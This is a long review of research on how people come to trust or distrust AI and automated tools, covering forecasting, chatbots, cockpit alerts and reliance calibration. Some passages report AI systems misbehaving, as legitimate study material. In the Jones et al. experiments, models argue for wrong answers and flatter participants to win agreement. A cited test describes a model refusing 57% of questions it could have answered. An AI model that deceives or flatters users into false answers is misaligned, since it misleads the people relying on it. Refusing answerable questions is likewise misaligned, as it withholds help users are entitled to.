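Almost as many people used the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, even though a change of 2 can correct little of an average error of 17.5. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved each forecast by only 1.33 on average. People seem to have wanted a say in the answer more than the power to correct it. Those who could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

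Being able to adjust a model's forecasts also helped people keep their confidence in it after they saw its errors. In a further experiment with 818 people, some had to accept the model's forecasts as they were, while others could adjust them. Dietvorst and colleagues then told everyone how far off the forecasts had been. Only the people who had been unable to make changes became significantly less satisfied with the method and less confident in it. For the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of the others.

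Too much control over a model's forecasts can make them less accurate. In the second round, people who changed the forecasts freely were off by 20.3 percentiles on average. Those who could change them by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, about the same as people who used the model alone (18.2) and much better than those who relied on themselves (24.5). People chose their own method in that round, so careless forecasters may have favoured some methods.

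Dietvorst and colleagues found that people preferred forecasts they could modify, even when the forecasts came from another person rather than a machine. Sunstein and Gaffe list a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion, and give the example of people who find their own way instead of using a GPS. Control may also reduce the damage from badly timed errors. In *When Algorithms Err* (2023), the timing of an algorithm's errors no longer had a significant effect once users had more control over how to use its predictions.

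Editing a chatbot's draft might work in the same way, though this is an inference from experiments on numerical forecasts. The bookkeeper can change a clumsy sentence and send the email as her own, so she may see a poor draft as unfinished work but a poor forecast she couldn't change as a failure. She also doesn't have to commit to using the chatbot for her next 20 emails, unlike the participants, who had to commit to a forecasting method.

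The bookkeeper's edits are also more likely than a forecaster's to be improvements. She can usually tell when an email is rude or gets a client's name wrong, whereas a forecaster who changes a percentile doesn't know the right answer. It may therefore be better to let her edit emails freely than to limit her changes.

Editing could make the bookkeeper more confident in a letter without making its content more accurate. The students' forecasts came from the same model whether or not people could change them, but those who could had a higher opinion of the model. If she spends ten minutes improving the tone of a letter about tax, she may feel that she has checked it and still miss a wrong tax rate. Being able to edit would then encourage what Lee and See call misuse.

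### Blaming all AI for one failure

One system's error can also affect people's opinion of other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 studies of public services with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care allowance fell from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate in Kentucky.

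The average was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. The differences were about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In another study, people's scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge did not change the effect.

Longoni and colleagues think people generalise more from algorithms than from humans because they see algorithms as all alike. To test this, they told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, so the algorithms had very little in common. Other participants weren't told this. Matching groups read about human officials instead.

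| Expected likelihood of another failure (1 to 7) | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| No information about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Told that they differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The information removed most of the gap, and what remained wasn't statistically significant. Human oversight had a similar effect. After reading about an algorithm's failure, people gave an average rating of 5.39 to another algorithm working alone and 4.30 to one that only assisted a human decision-maker.

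These studies lacked a comparison group that read about no failure, so some of the gap might exist before any bad news, if people expect algorithms to be worse than officials at calculating benefits. The researchers partly addressed this by telling participants in several studies that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong on average. The drop in the table also suggests that generalising contributes to the gap, although telling people that systems have little in common strongly hints that they shouldn't generalise.

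Generalising from one AI system to another is sometimes reasonable. Two chatbots with different names may run on the same language model and share its weaknesses, whereas two states' benefit systems may be unrelated. A user who can't tell which products are related has some reason to be wary of all of them.

This might also help explain why surveys find low trust in AI. Someone who reads about a benefits algorithm's failure could report less trust in "AI" to a pollster, yet keep using a chatbot whose strengths and weaknesses they know well. Longoni and colleagues did find that reading about failures affected people's willingness to use services they knew less well. In their study, some parents and expectant parents read about an algorithm's failure and others read about a person's. The first group was less willing to apply for family benefits that an algorithm would calculate than the second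 group was to apply to a person.

After a mistake, people can lose more confidence in a machine than they would in a person, yet blame the machine less. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a human, and a finding that people react less negatively to a company when an algorithm caused the harm.

### When to expect aversion or appreciation

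The bookkeeper could show both reactions in the same week. Suppose her firm buys software that forecasts when clients will pay and doesn't let her change the dates. She trusts the forecasts she used to make herself, because the task seems to require personal knowledge and she believes she knows which clients are having a bad year. Since she also sees every miss and can't correct any, she is likely to reject the software even if its forecasts are more accurate than hers on average.

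Suppose someone asks a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas and sees it make mistakes. She will probably keep asking, because she can't easily write the formulas herself, writing them doesn't require knowing any particular person, and she can fix or discard a bad one. If she had never seen the chatbot make a mistake, she might even prefer its formulas to a colleague's.

The experiments mostly varied one or two of these conditions at a time, so they don't establish which matters most when they conflict. The experienced programmers in METR's study saw AI's errors constantly and could do the work very well themselves, so by those conditions alone they should have been strongly averse to it. Yet by METR's second experiment, many developers wouldn't work without AI. They could change or throw away anything it wrote, which may be why its errors didn't drive them away, though the tools had also improved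 by then.

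## Which kinds of mistake cost a tool most trust

Two tools can make the same number of mistakes and lose different amounts of trust, depending on how easy the failed tasks seem. A bookkeeper will probably stop giving tax work to an assistant who gets a short sum wrong, but she may not mind much if the assistant misreads an obscure tax rule. Many people judge AI tools the same way, although a mistake on an easy task can be much weaker evidence of poor ability at harder tasks when a machine makes it than when a person does.

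### What an easy mistake is evidence of

The inference works for people because the same ability helps them with easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all assistants are good and half are poor, with these (invented) chances of making a mistake:

| Task | Good assistant gets it wrong | Poor assistant gets it wrong | Chance that an assistant who got it wrong is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sum | 1% | 20% | 95% |
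| Hard tax question | 40% | 80% | 67% |

A poor assistant is 20 times as likely as a good one to get the sum wrong, but only twice as likely to get the tax question wrong, so a wrong sum is much stronger evidence of low ability. Correct answers are more informative on the harder task, the tax question. A correct answer there raises the chance that the assistant is good from 50% to 75%, while a correct sum raises it only to 55%.

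Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that ChatGPT did not fit this pattern. They gave it 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, and it failed about as often on problems that were easy for people as on hard ones. Failing an easy problem was therefore no worse a sign than failing a hard one. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old, but the same reasoning applies to any tool with jagged performance.

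People expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems they found harder themselves. The 911 participants who predicted its results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% for the hardest, which was too low. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that when people predicted an AI model's decisions, their predictions were closer to what humans chose than to what the model chose.

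### Evidence that easy mistakes cost more

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two studies in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it made mistakes only on difficult trials or on both kinds. In both studies, people who saw the aid make mistakes on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and they did worse overall.

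Dreyfuss and Raux found a smaller effect with ChatGPT. Participants estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, saw its result on another problem, and then estimated again. Judging from the paper's regression results, their estimates fell only about 5 percentage points further after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a harder one. The gap was about 11 points when participants were predicting another person's results. Both figures are rough, but people seem to draw the same inference about ChatGPT as about a person, perhaps more weakly.

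The same researchers also studied mistakes that seem strange. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting advice chatbot, misunderstood the question. Every answer was useless, but some misunderstandings were ones a reasonable person might make. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

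Afterwards, participants chose between a link to the chatbot, Dewey, and a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Few people in either group went on to use it (3.3% and 1.3%). Other parents had rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, so some participants probably rejected a good tool because its mistakes were strange.

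Mistakes on easy tasks are also easier to notice, which could explain some of their effect on trust. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether 30 sentences carried the right label, "laptop" or "jacket". A sentence about pockets and a hood was easy to judge, while one about buying "a new cheap one" was impossible. Each participant saw one set of labels. Three of the sets had eight wrong labels, making them 73% accurate.

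| Where the eight mistakes were | Share of labels participants agreed with | Accuracy they estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% |

People gave the lowest estimate when the mistakes were on easy sentences, but that estimate was close to the share of labels they had agreed with. They seem to have counted the mistakes they saw without giving extra weight to easy ones. On the impossible sentences, participants accepted 67% of the labels though only 20% were right, and some said they agreed when in doubt. Papenmeier and colleagues didn't tell participants that a machine had produced the labels, so these results may apply to mistakes by people as well as machines.

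If people penalise only the mistakes they notice, a tool can lose the most trust over its least harmful errors. A bookkeeper may trust a chatbot less after it gets her client's name wrong, even though she can correct the name in seconds. A wrong tax rate could cost her far more, but it won't affect her trust if she doesn't notice it. Chatbots may make this problem worse. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating chatbots' answers were worse at recognising errors when the answers were more plausible and fluent. A developer who removed only the obvious mistakes could increase people's trust by more than the improvement in reliability justified.

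### An experiment where easy mistakes cost no more

Anthis and colleagues found no clear difference between how much mistakes on easy tasks and mistakes on hard ones reduced people's use of an AI tool, though they had expected the easy ones to reduce it more. Their 577 participants first watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the requests themselves, and earned 50 cents for each success.

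The bidding rules gave people a reason to bid what they thought the tool was worth. For each diagram, the software drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price, not their bid, and used the tool, while everyone else kept their money. Suppose someone thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes an attempt worth 30 cents on average. If they bid 40 cents, they might have to pay 35. If they bid 20, they might miss a chance to use the tool for 25. Their best bid is 30 cents, so the bids measure how much money people would risk on the tool rather than what they say about it.

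| Mistakes seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One in ten | $0.27 |
| Three in ten | $0.24 |
| Five in ten | $0.21 |
| On the simplest diagrams | $0.23 |
| On the most complex diagrams | $0.25 |

More mistakes led to lower bids, but the difference in bids between easy and hard mistakes was not statistically significant. The margin of error still allows a gap of about three cents, which is as large as the effect of seeing three mistakes instead of one, so the experiment is good evidence only against a larger effect.

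The bids also fell less than the tool's success rate did. A bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance of success, although the tool had succeeded nine times in ten, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42% after it had succeeded half the time. Some participants may have disliked the risk of losing money or doubted that they could write a good request, so the bids don't reflect only how reliable they thought the tool was.

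Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may care more about whether a tool is predictable than whether it resembles a person. They distinguish alignment, which is how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected, from clarity, which is how sure the user is of those strengths and weaknesses. In this experiment, the demonstration ran roughly in order of difficulty, so both patterns of failure were easy to spot. Someone who saw the tool fail on the simple diagrams and succeed on the complex ones was surprised but knew when to use it, as someone with the table of Tool B's results would.

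The explanation is untested. Anthis and colleagues propose experiments in which the failures are random or depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect such failures to reduce use more than mistakes on easy tasks do. Their explanation could also account for the parents' reaction to Dewey, since someone who has seen it answer a question about car seats with advice on baby food can't predict which question it will get wrong next. But the two experiments differ in many other ways.

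Two other results from the diagram experiment suggest that easy mistakes matter somewhat. Participants' expectations of how much AI would help them fell more after easy mistakes than after hard ones, although their bids did not. And among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy mistakes bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replicating. A plausible explanation is that people who know little about AI judge it by what they know about people.

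### Mistakes that people could excuse

People may mark a tool down heavily even for a mistake they could have made themselves. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments with 33 people each. Participants saw sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, with a red highlight on everyone an AI system had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control the mistakes. Participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

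In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 when the system found everyone, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain view. An excusable miss lowered the rating by 29 points, and an obvious one lowered it by only 12 more. Even when the missed person was barely visible, the rating was only about 70.

The danger to the missed person had the largest effect. Among the hard-to-see cases, the average rating was 36 when the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 when they were far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the system's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger, but they seem to have judged it on whether it would prevent a collision. That standard may be unfair given the system's task, but it is sensible for deciding whether to use the system on a train.

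The average rating was 69 when the system missed someone in two of the ten images and 56 when it missed them in three, but no lower when it missed them in all ten. Each further error seems to matter less to people, although Müller didn't test that explanation.

People may be even less forgiving of excusable mistakes than these ratings suggest. The people in the simulation who were hard to see were often farther from the train, so participants may have been lenient because there was less danger rather than because the task was hard. The participants were also members of the public rating a simulation, and railway safety experts might judge the same mistakes differently.

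### Misses and false alarms

A detection aid can fail to warn when something is there (a miss) or warn when nothing is there (a false alarm). Designers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence the aid needs before it warns.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared two settings of an alert for aircraft on a collision course. Student pilots watched a traffic display while keeping a cursor on a target, a task that stood in for flying the plane. Twelve pilots used each setting of a simple on-or-off alert.

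| Result | Cautious about warning | Quick to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Warned of a real conflict | 36 | 42 |
| Missed a real conflict | 10 | 4 |
| False alarm | 10 | 16 |
| Correctly stayed silent | 24 | 18 |

Both settings were right 60 times out of 80, or 75%. But the cautious alert was right in 78% of its warnings and 71% of its silences, while the quick alert was right in 72% of its warnings and 82% of its silences. This difference matters because people respond to warnings and silences separately.

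When a tool often raises false alarms, people learn to respond slowly to its warnings or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When it often misses real problems, people learn to keep watching for themselves even when the alert is silent, which takes attention away from their other work. The bookkeeper might do the same with software that flags suspicious invoices. She might start dismissing its warnings without looking if it flags too many good invoices, or go back to reading every invoice if it lets bad ones through.

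The pilots did better with the alert that was quick to warn. They were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, and their tracking error was about 11% lower, which would fit with their spending less time checking the display. In some conditions they took about a second longer to respond, which is some sign of the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why detection improved so much, and the groups were small.

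They also warn against applying the result to rarer dangers. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a collision course. If only 1 in 100 had been, and the quick alert had still flagged the same shares of dangerous and harmless aircraft, about 98% of its warnings would have been false, and few pilots would keep responding to it promptly.

Studies differ on whether false alarms or misses reduce trust more. Müller cites several in which false alarms did more harm, mostly with targets that were hard to see. In Madhavan and colleagues' second study, the two had similar effects. In Müller's second experiment, false alarms received an average rating of 79 and misses 65, but the difference disappeared when the missed person or wrongly highlighted object was away from the tracks and not close to the train.

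The consequences of each error probably explain some of this disagreement. A train that brakes for a safety vest runs late, but one that doesn't brake for a person may kill them. Kocielnik and colleagues studied software that found meeting requests in emails and scheduled them, according to Papenmeier and colleagues. Users thought the software was more accurate when it was set to avoid misses, even though this meant more false alarms. Deleting an unwanted calendar entry is presumably less trouble than missing a meeting.

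### Invented facts, omissions and refusals

The categories "miss" and "false alarm" fit chatbots only loosely. An omission, such as leaving a deadline out of a summary, is clearly a miss, but an invented fact could be either. If the chatbot's task is to find facts, an invented one is a false alarm because the chatbot reports something that doesn't exist. If the chatbot should also warn users when it doesn't know something, inventing a fact without a warning is a miss, and refusing to answer a question it could have answered is a false alarm.

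If we treat a chatbot's expressions of doubt as warnings, research on alarms suggests two guesses about how people might respond. Someone who has caught the chatbot confidently inventing facts has reason to check everything it says, like a pilot whose alert system misses conflicts. Someone who sees "consult a professional" under every answer may stop reading the warnings, including any that matter.

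Developers face a trade-off similar to the one faced by the designers of the cockpit alert. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an older Meta model, had the lowest rate of made-up answers among the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. The paper also cites research in which users consistently preferred full answers to refusals. One reason may be that users notice every refusal but not every invented fact. If so, a more cautious chatbot could lose trust at first even though its answers were more reliable.

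People's reactions also depend on what the mistake suggests about the next answer. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people three conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice pointed it out. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who was interested in engineering, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another, it invented a research article. In the third, it got the time of a reservation wrong.

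Participants rated how angry they would be and whether they would stop using the chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 3.7 for the invented article, 3.4 for the wrong time and 3.3 for the biased suggestion, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after the other two mistakes. They may have seen the wrong time as a slip with time zones, and the invented article as a sign that the chatbot would make up other things too.

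In written comments, 40% of participants called the biased suggestion minor and 19% called it major. Ashktorab and colleagues used only one example of each kind of mistake, so people might have reacted very differently to a wrong medical dose than to a wrong reservation time. Alice also noticed every mistake, but real users often miss mistakes.

Many people don't trust chatbots less after seeing them invent facts. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of those who lost a lot of trust had not known that chatbots invent facts, and probably lost it when the survey showed them an example. Others already trusted chatbots only for some purposes. One participant would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions, especially on subjects they knew nothing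 about.

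## How well users learn how often a tool is right

Trusting a chatbot less after it makes a mistake helps only if users get better at deciding which answers to accept. A bookkeeper who catches an invented tax rule might check tax answers more carefully, or she might reject good answers along with bad ones. To tell which has happened, researchers have to look separately at how people respond to right answers and to wrong ones.

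Suppose Ana, Ben and Carol ask the same tool the same ten questions. It gets seven right and three wrong.

| | Ana | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers followed, out of 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Right answers followed, out of 7 | 7 (100%) | 5 (71%) | 6 (86%) |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 3 | 0 (0%) | 1 (33%) | 2 (67%) |
| Calibration score | 0 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The score is the sum of the two percentages, written as fractions, minus 1. Someone who follows every right answer and rejects every wrong one scores 1. Someone who follows right and wrong answers equally often scores 0, whether they follow all of them, none of them or half of them at random.

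Ana relies on the tool the most and follows every right answer, but she can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Ben follows 70% of the answers from a tool that is right 70% of the time, so his overall reliance matches its reliability exactly. Yet he follows 71% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, about what he would get by picking seven answers at random. Carol follows as many answers as Ben but chooses much better.

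The best score doesn't always bring the best result. If a right answer is worth $100, a wrong one costs $400 and a rejected one is worth nothing, Ana loses $500, Ben loses $300 and Carol gains $200. If a wrong answer costs only $20, Ana gains the most, $640, while Carol gains $580 and Ben $460. Following every answer makes sense when mistakes are cheap, and people can do it without learning anything about the tool.

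*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell sound output from flawed output and act on the difference. A user can also be calibrated more coarsely, by relying more on good tools than on bad ones. This takes less skill because the user only needs to know how often each tool has been right.

### Learning with and without the right answers

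*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested both abilities. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard enough that students got about half right, about what guessing would give.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Depending on the participant's group, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether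 the participant switched.

Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants unsure of their answer (first two experiments)** | | |
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
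| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| **Participants sure of their answer (third experiment)** | | |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the accurate model than on the always-wrong one. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference, since reliance was 48% for the always-wrong model and 38% for the accurate one, a gap well within chance.

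The 67% is a failure rate. In the third experiment, the researchers picked a final question that each participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and every model then gave an argument for the wrong answer. Two-thirds of the people who had learned that their model was accurate switched from their right answer to the model's wrong one. They knew the model's record but still couldn't recognise the exception. They were becoming more like Ana in the table of bookkeepers.

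The participants had just watched the model fail four times out of four, yet 61% of them still followed it on a question where they were close to guessing. When a question has only two options, an adviser known to be always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other option.

They also knew that it was a poor adviser. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 on average. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, people said that the always-right model had made incorrect statements less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on the same kind of scale), but they still followed each model's advice about 90% of the time.

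Like survey respondents, the participants used a tool they doubted. Checking the tool's answers can justify this, but the rules prohibited participants from looking anything up.

### Telling right advice from wrong

Jones and colleagues also checked whether people resisted the model's arguments more when its answer was wrong. They included only conversations in which the model and the participant disagreed and the model's record was unrelated to whether it was right, so that the record wouldn't affect the result. Across the four experiments, people switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a calibration score of 0.10.

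Prior knowledge made a large difference. Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones for participants who were 50% confident in their original answer. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points, mostly because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade. Unfortunately, people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

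Even when participants resisted false claims, they drew no conclusion about the model making them. In the early conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback accepted 81% of the model's true answers and 48% of its false ones when they initially disagreed. Although they had often rejected false answers, by the fifth conversation they trusted the always-wrong model as much as the other one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to decide that the model was unreliable.

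### Models and people as advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, an old model by late 2026, with human advisers. The researchers recruited 386 adults online. Some of them advised the others and, like GPT-5, were told to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, including those where the two sides agreed from the start, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was human.

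Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or a model, so this doesn't test whether people prefer advice with an AI label. Of those who talked to the model, 94% guessed that it was one, but the model also argued differently. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. Even when defending a true answer, human advisers often made false statements, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity".

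Before either had a record, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in a first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50%. A good record then made the model more persuasive but did not help the human advisers.

| Share who switched in the fifth conversation | Model | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser had always been right | 90% | 51% |
| Adviser had been right half the time | 55% | 45% |
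| Adviser was now right | 78% | 65% |
| Adviser was now wrong | 63% | 33% |

People advised by the model had a calibration score of 0.15, and people advised by a human had a score of 0.32 (bottom two rows). The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that people can more easily spot a bad argument from a clumsy adviser than from a fluent one.

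These percentages may not apply directly to everyday use. Each participant had five conversations in one sitting, and in the first experiment the conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The questions were hard and had two options, and nobody earned anything for a right answer. The participants in the first three experiments were all psychology students at one American university. The older participants in the fourth experiment always got feedback, so their results offer no evidence about learning without feedback.

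The models' arguments for false answers were also meant to mislead people. Most chatbot errors are accidental, and an accidental error may come with hesitant wording or contradictions that reveal it. But a mostly accurate tool rarely makes such errors, so users have less to learn from than they would after four failures in a row.

### Where feedback comes from

The bookkeeper finds out quickly when one of the chatbot's spreadsheet formulas is wrong, but she may wait a year to find out whether a tax answer was right. If a client ignores an email the chatbot drafted, she can't tell whether the wording was bad or the client had no money. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest that her trust in the chatbot's formulas should become fairly accurate, while her trust in its tax answers could stay as it was at the start.

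Users can get feedback on a tool's reliability by checking its answers. A check may catch an error, and it also helps a new user judge how far to trust later answers, so it is worth more to her than the error it might prevent. But many people don't check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a global survey in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it.

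Even someone who checks every answer learns slowly how often a tool is right. A tool that is right 90% of the time makes two mistakes in 20 answers on average, but a tool that is right 80% of the time has about a 21% chance of making two or fewer. So after 20 checks, the bookkeeper could easily mistake the worse tool for the better one, even though it errs twice as often. She also needs a separate set of checks for each subject, and may have to start again when a new version comes out.

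If she doesn't check, she learns only from the errors she happens to notice. Suppose the tool is right with probability p and she notices a share s of its errors. The accuracy she will seem to observe is:

1 − s(1 − p)

If a tool is right 80% of the time and a user notices 40% of its errors, it will seem to her to be right 92% of the time. More experience would make her more confident in that figure without correcting it, because she would still see 92% after a thousand answers.

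### How trust moves from one answer to the next

Research on older automation shows in more detail how people use feedback. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 adults looked at 150 pictures and then tried to identify which of two pictures they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

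| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues found that an aid's failure lowered participants' trust by about 4.3 points on average, while a success raised it by about 1.6, so each failure undid nearly three successes. If those averages held throughout, an aid would have to be right about 73% of the time to keep trust from falling. Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance, but with only one or two failures in a long run of successes, whereas some of Yang and colleagues' participants saw 12 failures in 40 trials.

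It is tempting to call this unfair to the machine, but someone keeping an honest running average would do much the same. Such a person updates their estimate of the aid's accuracy like this:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

The result is 100 for a success and 0 for a failure, and k controls how much weight the latest result gets. If the old estimate is 75 and k is 0.05, a success raises the estimate by 1.25 points and a failure lowers it by 3.75. The failure changes the estimate three times as much because it is further from what the person expected. The more reliable people think a tool is, the more a single failure should lower their estimate.

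Other changes in trust in the table are harder to justify. The aid was equally wrong in the fourth and sixth rows, but people who had ignored its bad advice and got the right answer lost less trust than people who had followed it. They seem to have judged the aid partly by their own results. A correct recommendation also raised trust more among people who had chosen the wrong picture than among people who had already chosen the right one. That is a reasonable way to judge whether an aid is useful, but a correct recommendation is no better evidence of how often the aid is right when the person needed the help.

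These quirks did little harm overall. People came to trust the more accurate aids more, and they did so within about ten minutes because they got feedback every time. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. The trust scale ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", so a rating of 57 for the 70% aid isn't necessarily too low.

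Trust in chatbots seems to start high and then mostly fall. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave feedback, when people disagreed with the model that was right half the time, the share who accepted its answer fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. For the model that was always right, the share had less room to rise and went from 80% to 95%.

In the survey of 187 users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, about half said that made-up answers hadn't changed their trust. This may be partly because 82% had already heard of hallucinations, and people who expect a chatbot to invent things now and then have little reason to change their estimate of its reliability when it does. But only 68% were sure that they had encountered a hallucination themselves, and 14% couldn't say, so some people's trust may have stayed the same because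 they didn't notice the made-up answers.

About one in nine participants described adjusting their trust to the situation. One participant trusted a chatbot's answers completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% when they had to be correct. A chatbot is no less accurate when the question matters more, so the participant was probably describing reliance rather than trust.

### Confident wording and visible reasoning

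Without feedback, people have to judge an answer by how it looks. Many chatbots now show their reasoning before or alongside an answer, which should help because readers can check each step. Park and colleagues tested how well 800 people could check such reasoning. Each participant saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI system's judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind that judgement. The researchers left some of the explanations intact and put one kind of error into the others.

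| Explanation | Said it contained an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error added | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

People accepted 84% of the sound explanations. Calibration scores, which combine this rate with the share of flawed explanations people caught, were about 0.5 for contradictions and invented details but only 0.24 for missing steps. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models and found that missing steps were the most common flaw, so visible reasoning helps readers least with the error they are most likely to encounter.

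The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Some used phrases such as "without doubt", some used "might" and "perhaps", and others were in between. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%. That would lower a 69% chance of spotting a contradiction to about 58%. Yet confident wording had no measurable effect on how much people said they trusted the system, so asking only about trust would have missed the harm.

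Readers outside the study probably catch fewer errors than this, because the researchers asked every participant directly whether the reasoning contained one. But the test was also unusually hard. People disagree about moral questions, so participants could not look up the right verdict, whereas someone reading an explanation of a spreadsheet formula can try the formula. Participants who agreed with the system's verdict also tended to trust the system and find fewer faults in its reasoning.

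More text can also make an answer more convincing, although it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of content. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a one-line hint with the model's answer instead of a conversation. When the model's answer was always wrong, the hints changed 17% of people's final answers and the conversations changed 42%. Longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones, so having an argument at all seems to matter more than its length.

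Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When a model flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

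References have a similar effect. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites research in which people trusted answers more when they came with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, but lost that trust if they looked the references up.

### Tools that sometimes decline to answer

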